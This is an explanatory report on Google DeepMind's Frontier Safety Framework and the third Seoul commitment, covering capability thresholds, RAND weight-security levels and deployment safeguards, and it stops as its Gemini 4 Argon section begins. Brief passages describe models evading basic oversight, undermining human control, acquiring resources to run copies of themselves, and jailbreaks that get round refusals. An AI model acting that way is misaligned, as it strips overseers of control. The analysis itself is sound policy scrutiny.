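# Google DeepMind and Seoul Commitment III: Matching Safeguards to Risk Thresholds

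## What the third Seoul commitment asks, and how to test whether it was met

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary pledges on how AI companies will manage severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies signed them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (listed with its AI laboratory as "Google / Google DeepMind"), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The Seoul Declaration, which governments agreed at the same summit, is a separate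 document.

No regulator enforces the pledges. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the press release but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the full text, each company agreed to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many missed that deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories still without a framework in November 2025.

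Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates version 1.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) to 17 May 2024, four days before the company signed the Seoul commitments, and version 2.0 to 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Google still treats the commitments as current. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) cited them as the background to joint work with the Korean AI Safety Institute. The open questions are therefore what the Framework contains and whether Google acted on it.

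### Commitments I, II and III as three steps

Commitment I requires signatories to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which they deploy it, and how well their existing mitigations (measures that lower risk) work.

Under commitment II, each company must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and must monitor how close its models come to those thresholds. It should also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable.

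Commitment III requires a company to explain "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented to keep risks within defined thresholds". The text gives two examples. One is "modifying system behaviours", which would cover training a model to refuse certain requests. The other is "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

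Commitment IV applies when a model meets or exceeds a risk threshold. The company must set out the process it will follow, and may continue only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Commitment III depends heavily on the thresholds set under commitment II. If a company's threshold is vague, the company can't show that risk stays within it, however good its safeguards are. A footnote to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment context or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

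### Google's thresholds measure capability

Google took the first of those options. It built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which version 1.0 defined as levels at which, "absent mitigation measures, models may pose heightened risk". The current version, 3.1 (2026), specifies heightened risk "of severe harm". To set a CCL, Google traces the main paths by which a model could cause harm in a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, then identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. One CCL in version 1.0 was the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

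A CCL is therefore a capability threshold, which marks what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold marks how much harm someone is prepared to accept and at what likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI equivalent might cap the percentage-point increase in the likelihood that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

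Equally capable models can pose different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. It depends on mitigations too, which is what matters for commitment III.

A little notation makes the difficulty easier to see. Write R(c, m) for the expected harm from a model with capability c under mitigations m: the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up. Write T for the most expected harm the company will tolerate. Keeping risk within a risk threshold means showing that

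R(c, m) ≤ T.

A capability threshold sets the value of c at which the company has to start considering m, but it does not supply T. Most mitigations leave c roughly unchanged. A filter on a model's answers or a locked-down server lowers the risk without making the model less capable, so a model that has passed a CCL is usually still past it once Google has applied every safeguard it has. An outsider therefore can't use the CCL to tell when mitigation is sufficient.

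*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that does not state its risk tolerance sets one implicitly through the mitigations it chooses. Third parties then have little to hold the company to, and a later weakening of standards is harder to spot. The paper, from the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks and found none that expressed tolerance as a product of probability and severity. Google DeepMind scored 10% even for describing a tolerance in words, because it tied its CCLs to "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined none of those terms. OpenAI does describe severe harm, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state what probability of that harm it would accept.

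Version 3.1, published after that assessment, adds a glossary and a longer account of how Google decides that a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't close the gap. Google writes that residual risk should come down to "acceptable levels, as determined by" the capability levels, but it defines those by what a model can do and by the unquantified phrase about severe harm. This looks close to circular. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says this is because the science is immature.

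In Google's defence, the footnote to the Seoul commitments expressly allows capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found to be the most common kind in the industry. Google is also not unusual in leaving out the numbers, since company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a hard numerical limit would tempt a company to produce low estimates.

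But they also want companies to define risk thresholds first, then use them to work out where the capability thresholds should sit and which safeguards should go with them. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to ship, that whatever risk remains is acceptable. Google has published capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that would justify them. This does not by itself breach commitment III, but it makes compliance hard to check.

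### Four tests

The wording of commitment III supports four tests. They are a reading of the text, which contains no such checklist.

1. **Pairing.** The company names a mitigation for each threshold. This follows from "identified" and from the plural "thresholds".
2. **Coverage.** The mitigations include both safety measures, which act on how the model behaves or who can use it, and security measures, which protect the weights. The commitment mentions both kinds.
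3. **Sufficiency.** The company states how it will show that the mitigations are enough. Without this, the words "to keep risks within" do no work.
4. **Implementation.** The company actually put the mitigations in place, and did so in time.

Suppose a company sells a model that knows a great deal about locks. It sets one threshold, which a model reaches when it can talk a novice through opening most household doors. Once a model reaches that level, the company will answer lock-picking questions only for users who prove they are locksmiths, and it will store the weights where no single employee can copy them. The plan passes the pairing test, since the one threshold has mitigations attached, and the coverage test, since it deals with both use and theft. The locksmith check alone would not cover theft, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without it.

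To test sufficiency, suppose the company announces that it will tolerate at most 10 extra burglaries a year. It estimates that 1,000 would-be burglars will try the model each year, that the check will stop 99% of them, and that half of those who get through will succeed. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 burglaries, which is within the limit. If testers then find that the check stops only 95%, the estimate rises to 25 and the plan fails. (A fuller estimate would add the risk from stolen weights.) Publishing these numbers lets critics say which ones they think are wrong. Without the limit of 10, the company could call either 5 or 25 burglaries acceptable.

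Finally, suppose the company released the model in March but didn't switch on the locksmith check until June. The document would still pass the first three tests, even though the model was available for three months without the safeguard.

A company could define sufficiency without a number by committing to a structured argument that independent reviewers could assess. This is roughly a safety case, which Google says it will make for models that reach a CCL. Someone outside the company should be able, in principle, to find the argument inadequate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests that thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model, and this standard also works well for sufficiency.

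The implementation test is the most open to challenge because commitment III, read narrowly, only obliges a company to "articulate" how it will implement mitigations. A company could then meet the commitment with a good plan that it never carried out. That reading is hard to sustain, since the signatories also undertook to develop and deploy their models in accordance with the commitments, and in commitment VI they promised to adhere to the first five. A reader who still prefers the narrow reading can treat implementation as a test of commitment VI and keep the other three tests for commitment III.

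The tests also differ in how much an outsider can settle. Checking pairing and coverage takes little more than the Framework itself. Version 1.0 did badly on pairing because Google listed its CCLs and several levels of security and deployment mitigation but left matching them to future work. In version 3.1, it recommends a security level for each CCL, using grades from the research organisation RAND. Coverage deserves a separate look because companies have neglected security before. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did worst on protecting model weights.

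Implementation is much harder to see from outside. Commitment VII calls for public transparency but lets companies withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Information about security arrangements could easily qualify for both exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Graders such as the Midas Project, which runs the Seoul Tracker, therefore rely mostly on what companies publish, and much of the available evidence about Google's implementation comes from the company itself.

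## Security for model weights at each capability level

Filters and account bans run on the company's servers, so they don't restrict someone who has stolen a model's weights. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. Google gave essentially this reason for protecting weights in version 1.0 of the Framework and has repeated it in every version since. In version 3.1, it added the related danger that someone could remove safeguards by altering the weights without authorisation.

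Stolen weights are also cheap to use. RAND (2024) cited reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The owner can't undo a leak. RAND counted at least one occasion, arguably two, on which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked permanently.

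Security also has to start earlier than other safeguards. Under version 3.1, Google requires deployment mitigations against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, but its security condition covers further development too.

### RAND's five levels

Google takes its security levels (SLs) from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND defines each level by the attacker a system at that level can probably stop. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

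- SL1: amateurs. One person with limited expertise spends several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2: professionals looking for an easy target. One capable person spends several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million. An insider, such as a disgruntled employee, has far less money and skill but already has access.
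- SL4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups. A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A thousand specialists spend years and up to $1 billion.

The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters most for Google's Framework. RAND's experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods, mostly against an average technology company with SL1 defences. They gave the SL2 attacker at most a 20% chance of succeeding through bribery or an employee's cooperation, and the SL3 attacker 60–80%. For finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, the estimates were 20–40% and 60–80%. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

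RAND also gives each level a "benchmark", a list of concrete measures that should roughly achieve that level. At SL2 a company encrypts its weights, guards its data centres and logs sensitive access. At SL3 it also runs an insider threat programme, requires several people to authorise sensitive access, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems.

### How Google assigned the levels

In version 1.0, Google described five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 2 limited any one person's ability to access the weights alone, and at level 4 people generally could not access them at all. But Google did not assign any of these levels to a CCL, so version 1.0 fails the pairing test.

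Google first matched levels to CCLs in version 2.0, where it replaced its own scale with RAND's.

| Capability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, later CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Two CCLs, no level | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber uplift ("enablement" in 1.0) | No level | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber autonomy | No level | SL2 | No separate CCL | No separate CCL |
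| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | No CCL | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | No level | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | No level | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Autonomy (acquiring resources and running copies of itself) | No level | CCL removed | No CCL | No CCL |
| Undermining human control | No CCL | Two CCLs, no level | Two CCLs, no level | One TCL, no level |

Version 2.0 of the Framework did not lower the security level promised for any CCL, because version 1.0 had promised none. Version 1.0 does sound stricter, since Google equated its level 1, the first step above ordinary practice, with "approximately RAND L3" and its level 4 with L5, while most CCLs later received only SL2. (Copies of the text can appear to say "RAND L3.5", but the 5 is a footnote marker.) That footnote cites RAND's 2023 interim report, while the later versions cite the 2024 final report. The comparison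 holds only if L3 in the interim report means the same as SL3 in the final one, which the Framework doesn't establish.

### The biological threshold in four versions

Version 1.0 had two biological CCLs. A model reached the first if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, and the second if it could help an expert (PhD or above) develop new ones that could cause a high-severity incident. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks had no CCL, although Google said it was already testing models for them.

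Version 2.0 replaced both with a single CBRN threshold. A model reached it if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses), making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Google did not say why it dropped the expert threshold. It recommended SL2, reasoning that a leak could be highly damaging but low-resourced actors were unlikely to pose much of a threat to the weights.

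In version 3.0, Google widened the group to "low to medium resourced actors" and based the threshold on uplift, meaning help beyond what people could manage without generative AI. The uplift must occur in "reference scenarios" and result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Including better-resourced actors may mean that more models reach the threshold, but the new wording is harder to check because the document doesn't define the scenarios or the scale, whereas a mass casualty event is recognisable.

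Google still recommended SL2. It acknowledged that defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, but argued that the actors who would gain most from the model were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third category of attackers, which SL3 is meant to stop. Version 3.1 keeps the definition and the argument but raises the recommended level to SL2+.

A weakness of the argument is that the person who misuses a model may not be the person who stole it. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them. A disgruntled employee with no interest in biology could post them online, where even a low-resourced actor could download them. RAND puts both the syndicate and the employee in the category that Google sets aside.

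### What Security Level 2+ adds

Security Level 2+ goes some way towards fixing this. Google defines it as RAND's SL2 with additional protection against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The additional measures may include:

- dedicated insider risk teams
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
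- a requirement to process untrusted inputs in sandboxes, which isolate them from other systems
- red-teaming (simulated attacks) that imitates well-resourced adversaries, including the skilled and persistent groups often linked to states
- active searches for intruders, with incident response around the clock

The attackers that Google names here are close to those RAND assigns to SL3, but the protection is weaker. Google describes its own SL3 as SL2+ with further measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Some of the measures left out of SL2+ are those that work best against insiders. RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights and to make them work through interfaces that resist copying. A background check may stop Google from hiring a thief, but limits on access also protect against an employee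 who decides to steal the weights later. SL2+ therefore belongs between SL2 and SL3. The move to SL2+ is still a real improvement, and it is the only time Google has raised a CCL's security level from one version to the next.

For the other two misuse CCLs, Google argues more openly that keeping out the most capable thieves isn't worth the drawbacks. It accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, and RAND reserves SL4 and SL5 for attackers of that kind. Google still stops at SL2+, because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation might limit the damage from a theft, and because stronger security would slow innovation. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where it expects harm to build up more slowly. These judgements may be correct, but Google doesn't quantify the damage or the slowdown in innovation, so outsiders can't test them.

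### AI research and the missing Autonomy threshold

Google recommends its highest security levels for models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones that have the other dangerous capabilities.

The threshold for acceleration has become vaguer. Version 1.0 gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and applied to any model that "can or has been used" to cause it. Since version 3.0, the CCL has had no number and has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. Under a literal reading, a model reaches this CCL only after the acceleration has happened, which is late to start building stronger security. The alert thresholds should give earlier warning if Google sets them well.

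For full automation of AI research, Google recommends SL4 and writes that a stolen model could be "catastrophic" if nobody has an effective defence. It doesn't explain why it recommends SL4 rather than SL5. A model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams is an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, which RAND designed SL5 to defend against.

A thief might also want the ideas behind a model, which can leak through source code, documents or a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the same approach to these ideas, but the levels in Google's Framework apply only to weights.

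In version 2.0, Google removed one of version 1.0's CCLs, Autonomy level 1. A model reached this level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google explained in a footnote that its new section on deceptive alignment (AI systems deliberately undermining human control) covered most of the advanced risk. For the risk of people misusing an autonomous model, it judged SL2 adequate and heightened deployment mitigations unnecessary.

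That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since the new section had no security levels. Google proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning for the first of its two CCLs and only future research for the second. The new CCLs measured whether a model understood its situation and could evade basic oversight, not whether it could pay for servers and copy itself. Version 3.1 replaces them with a TCL, again without a recommended security level. In its section on AI research, Google does note that securing weights also guards against a model copying itself out.

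### What a recommended level commits Google to

The levels in the table are Google's recommendations to the whole industry. Each is the minimum that Google thinks "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models at that CCL. Google says its own security may commonly exceed these levels, but it does not unconditionally promise to meet them.

Google also adopts RAND's goals without RAND's benchmarks. In its defense, Google can point to RAND's warning that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and its expectation that security teams will adapt them. Security measures also become outdated quickly. But a goal such as stopping most cybercrime syndicates is difficult to audit without an agreed list of measures, and Google's lists in versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain only things that a level "may include". Version 1.0 was more concrete, with specific measures for each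 level, such as tamper-resistant workstations for developers.

The largest qualification is that Google may accept less than the recommended level of security. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL meets the security condition if its protection reaches that level, or if Google "otherwise" judges the protection adequate. For example, Google may do so if the security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, or if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A model could therefore reach the CBRN threshold, have security below SL2+ and still comply with the Framework.

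The comparison with other companies' models has also become easier to satisfy. In version 2.0, Google said it might adjust a level if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 and later versions drop the condition about severe risks and require only that the other models be publicly available and have weaker security.

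There is little public evidence of how much difference this makes in practice. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that none of this is public. If that guess is right and holds for Google, SL2+ requires little that the company wasn't already close to doing.

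### Dependence on other companies

Google justifies these exceptions by arguing that securing weights is a collective problem. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If Google alone cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8⁴, or about 60%. If all five do the same, it falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any group of similar companies. Acting alone, Google would bear the full burden of its precautions, including slower research, while society got only a small part of the benefit it would get if every company took them. Google might also fall behind less careful companies, which would leave more of the frontier models with firms whose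 weights are easier to steal.

The argument is strongest where another developer has already published equivalent weights, because anyone can then get the capability for free and Google's precautions add almost no safety. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

In version 2.0, Google therefore wrote that its adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped those words in versions 3.0 and 3.1, but kept the claim that such measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also still says that the whole field must adopt SL4. Google has removed an explicit condition on the Framework as a whole, but the comparison with similar models preserves some of its effect.

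The objection is that the arithmetic changes when Google is ahead. If Google is the only company with a model at a given CCL, cutting its risk of theft from 20% to 2% cuts the total risk by the same amount. Some company will be first to reach each threshold, and the collective argument gives that company no reason to wait. Even in the example with five companies, Google's effort alone lowers the chance of a disaster by about seven percentage points, which is a lot if the disaster is a mass casualty attack.

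A rival's poorly protected weights may never leak, and until they do, better security at Google still removes one way for a thief to get the capability. If every company may justify its security level by pointing to the others, all of them can stay at a low level and call it adequate. The Seoul commitments offered a way to avoid this, because every signatory made the same pledge. Google could keep the sound part of its argument by treating the recommended level as a minimum and making an exception only where equivalent weights are already public.

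## Deployment safeguards and the decision to release

Most people who might misuse a Gemini model don't need to steal its weights, because they can use it through Google's own products. Deployment mitigations are meant to prevent this misuse. Google has a procedure for choosing these safeguards, testing them and deciding whether to release the model, rather than a fixed set for each CCL like the security levels it assigns.

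### The procedure in version 3.1

For the misuse thresholds, Google sets out this sequence:

1. Google runs early warning evaluations, which test whether a model has the capabilities that particular threat scenarios call for. It tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power, so that the results reflect what a determined user could get out of it.
2. It checks the results against an alert threshold, a warning mark below the CCL. The mark may also draw on expert judgement.
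3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.
4. If the model has reached a CCL or a TCL (a lower threshold, explained below), Google develops safeguards against that capability. They may include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and patches for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).
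5. Google tests the safeguards and assesses the residual risk.
6. If the model has reached a CCL, Google adds a safety case.
7. An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google releases the model outside the company only after that body approves.
8. After release, Google monitors incidents and may revise its assessment. Material changes to a safety case go back to the governance body.

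In version 1.0, Google aimed to evaluate its models on a schedule, at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining model size, data, algorithms and computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Google now tests a new frontier model before its first external release, then tests later versions if it judges that they are materially more capable. This handles sudden jumps in capability better than a schedule, but it replaces tests that others could see Google miss with Google's own judgement of what counts as material.

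Google may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it finds that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. Some recalibration is sensible, since an alert that always triggers too early is of little use. But Google hasn't committed to announcing such changes.

The procedure does not cover misuse by Google's own staff. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address that risk. A small private release, for example to trusted testers, can skip the capability assessment only if the governance body would still accept the residual risk if the model had reached the threshold.

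Google does not identify that body. Version 2.0 gave examples of who would approve response plans, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 mention only "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI writing in a personal capacity, criticises this part of the document as thin. Google doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

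### What a safety case has to show

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind researchers argued this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Once a model has reached a CCL, the developer can no longer make this argument about that capability, and the safety case has to rest largely on safeguards.

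For a model that could help with biological weapons, such a case might begin with the ways an attacker could use it and the safeguards that apply to each. The developer would then report tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests and how hard its refusals are to bypass. From these, the developer would estimate how much the release raises the likelihood of an attack, and argue that the increase is acceptable. Critics could challenge any of these steps if they could read the argument.

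Google doesn't promise to publish its safety cases, so people outside the company may never see them. It says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But if Google is satisfied with a safety case, it will presumably regard the risk as mitigated, so even this limited disclosure would not be called for.

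### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing harm on that scale. The model still needs safeguards, a residual risk assessment and approval before external release. But Google does not require a safety case or recommend a security level for TCLs, and it sets alert thresholds only for CCLs.

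The other TCL concerns misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model reaches this TCL if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, and may accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

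The GovAI review welcomes TCLs because they start the process before a risk becomes severe, and recommends that other companies consider something similar. It also finds both definitions too loose. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ essentially in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain the boundary between them, even though it determines whether Google has to make a safety case at all. The review calls the misalignment TCL arguably the most important one to get right, yet Google doesn't specify which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

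### From four levels to one process

Version 1.0 had four levels of deployment mitigation. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering. At level 1, Google would add the industry's usual safeguards against the specific capability, with periodic red-teaming. Level 2 required a safety case and a robustness target, and Google would deploy the model only after a red team showed that the safeguards met the target. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the capability, and Google described achieving this as an open research problem.

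Google never assigned these levels to CCLs. In version 2.0, it replaced them with a single process, derived from level 2, for every misuse CCL. Google reasoned that this process was worth applying to all of them and could also cover the risks for which it had envisaged level 3. This was an improvement, because every misuse CCL now had at least a procedure.

Version 2.0 dropped a useful requirement that Level 2 safeguards keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". Google never published an amount, but it would have had to choose one before testing the safeguards. Under version 2.0, a governance body only had to find the safety case "adequate". Google may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards because, as it explains in version 3.1, it can't always anticipate what future models will need.

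| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process at a misuse CCL | Four possible levels, none assigned | Safeguards and safety case | Safeguards and safety case | Safeguards, residual risk assessment and safety case |
| Releases needing approval | Depends on level | General public release | External release | External release |
| Internal use | Some protection at levels 2 and 3 | No approval required | Approval for large-scale use at AI-research CCLs | Approval for high-risk use at AI-research CCLs and the misalignment TCL |
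| Safeguards not ready | "Would put on hold", or add protocols | Plan "may involve" a hold | No sentence on holds | No sentence on holds |

Internal use matters for the AI-research CCLs because a company can speed up AI development without releasing a model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives this reason for extending Google's safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments. In version 3.1, Google replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", which it defines as uses that could enable severe threat scenarios. Examples of such uses include automating AI research and building the company's security infrastructure. The new test can cover a small team's dangerous use of a model, but it also lets Google exempt a very large deployment by classing it as low-risk.

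### When the safeguards are not ready

Version 1.0 contained the firmest wording on delay. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols. The second option gave Google considerable latitude, since those protocols could be as modest as more precise evaluations. But they had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google did not deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards.

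In version 2.0, Google wrote only that the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the sentence.

The loss is smaller than it looks for external releases. If Google can't release a model until a governance body accepts the residual risk, a model without adequate safeguards has to wait, even if this isn't called a hold. Under version 3.0, Google would accept the risk from a model at a CCL "if, for example," certain things were true. Version 3.1 is firmer in this respect because it removes "for example", which turns the examples into conditions.

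The change matters for development, where adequate security is the only condition on further training at a misuse CCL. Google doesn't specify what it would do if security fell short. Commitment IV covers development as well as deployment, so a reader would expect the Framework to explain when training stops.

### What counts as an acceptable level

Every route through the procedure ends in a judgement that risk has come down to an "acceptable level", which Google does not quantify. For misuse, Google lists factors that could inform the judgement, but does not weight them: how well the safeguards work, how likely and how damaging misuse would be, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse models with similar capabilities.

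The central test is how much a release would increase the likelihood of harm. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets risk build up across many. If ten releases each raise the yearly probability of a disaster by half a percentage point, together they raise it by five points, even though each increase might have looked acceptable on its own.

The allowance for rivals' models follows from the same test. If another company's public model has reached the same threshold and has less effective safeguards, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add materially to the risk. Whether this holds depends on how many of the people who get past Google's safeguards could already get past the rival's. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and a rival's model turns half of them away, so 500 get help. Google then releases an equally capable model that turns away 80%. If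 everyone who gets past Google's safeguards could already get past the rival's, the total stays at 500. But if success with one model is independent of success with the other, only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of people fail with both, so 600 get help, 100 more than before Google's release, even though Google's safeguards are better than the rival's.

So the argument depends on whether the same people can defeat both sets of safeguards, and Google doesn't explain how it would find out. The allowance is only one factor among several, and it doesn't help the company that first releases a model at a given threshold.

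Google's broader defence is that its safeguards are proportionate to the severity of the risk. Flynn and colleagues write that the Framework reserves the most rigorous governance for the most critical threats, while ordinary safeguards also apply below the CCLs. One good reason not to apply the strictest safeguards everywhere is that, as Google noted in version 1.0, dangerous capabilities can be closely tied to beneficial ones, and misuse can be hard to tell apart from legitimate use. For example, a filter that blocks every question about software flaws also blocks the people trying to fix them.

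However, Google also describes proportionality as "balancing safety with innovation". A company can reasonably weigh benefits when it sets a risk threshold. But if it weighs them again each time it decides whether a model is within the threshold, the threshold changes with every release, and a more useful model can pass at a level of risk that would have stopped a less useful one.

Outside review would make this discretion easier to trust. The GovAI review objects that Google may involve external experts "as needed" without committing to when it will involve them, what role they will have or what information they will receive. It notes that Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its reports on overall risk under certain conditions, and it suggests that Google publish similar reports.

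### Results for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Google's reports on individual models have become more detailed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed on CBRN risks. The report gave quantitative results with AI and human baselines and classified the model against Google's CBRN threshold. It came out weeks after the model, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) noted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The institute rated Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. That report covered more than ten CBRN evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons.

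On 1 August 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning. According to the newsletter *AI #128*, Google did not rule out a CBRN concern.

Starting with Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported its Framework results separately from the general model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a structured assessment under version 3.0 of the Framework, covering CBRN, cyber, manipulation and AI research, with an exploratory look at misalignment. The model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, and Google kept its mitigations active, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* entry on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents. For that result, the Framework called for a closer assessment and a response plan, but not a safety case.

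### Gemini 4 Argon, step by step

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The company has since added another model, Neon, to the range (Willison, 2026). Argon's assessment shows how the procedure works when a model may be at several thresholds at once.

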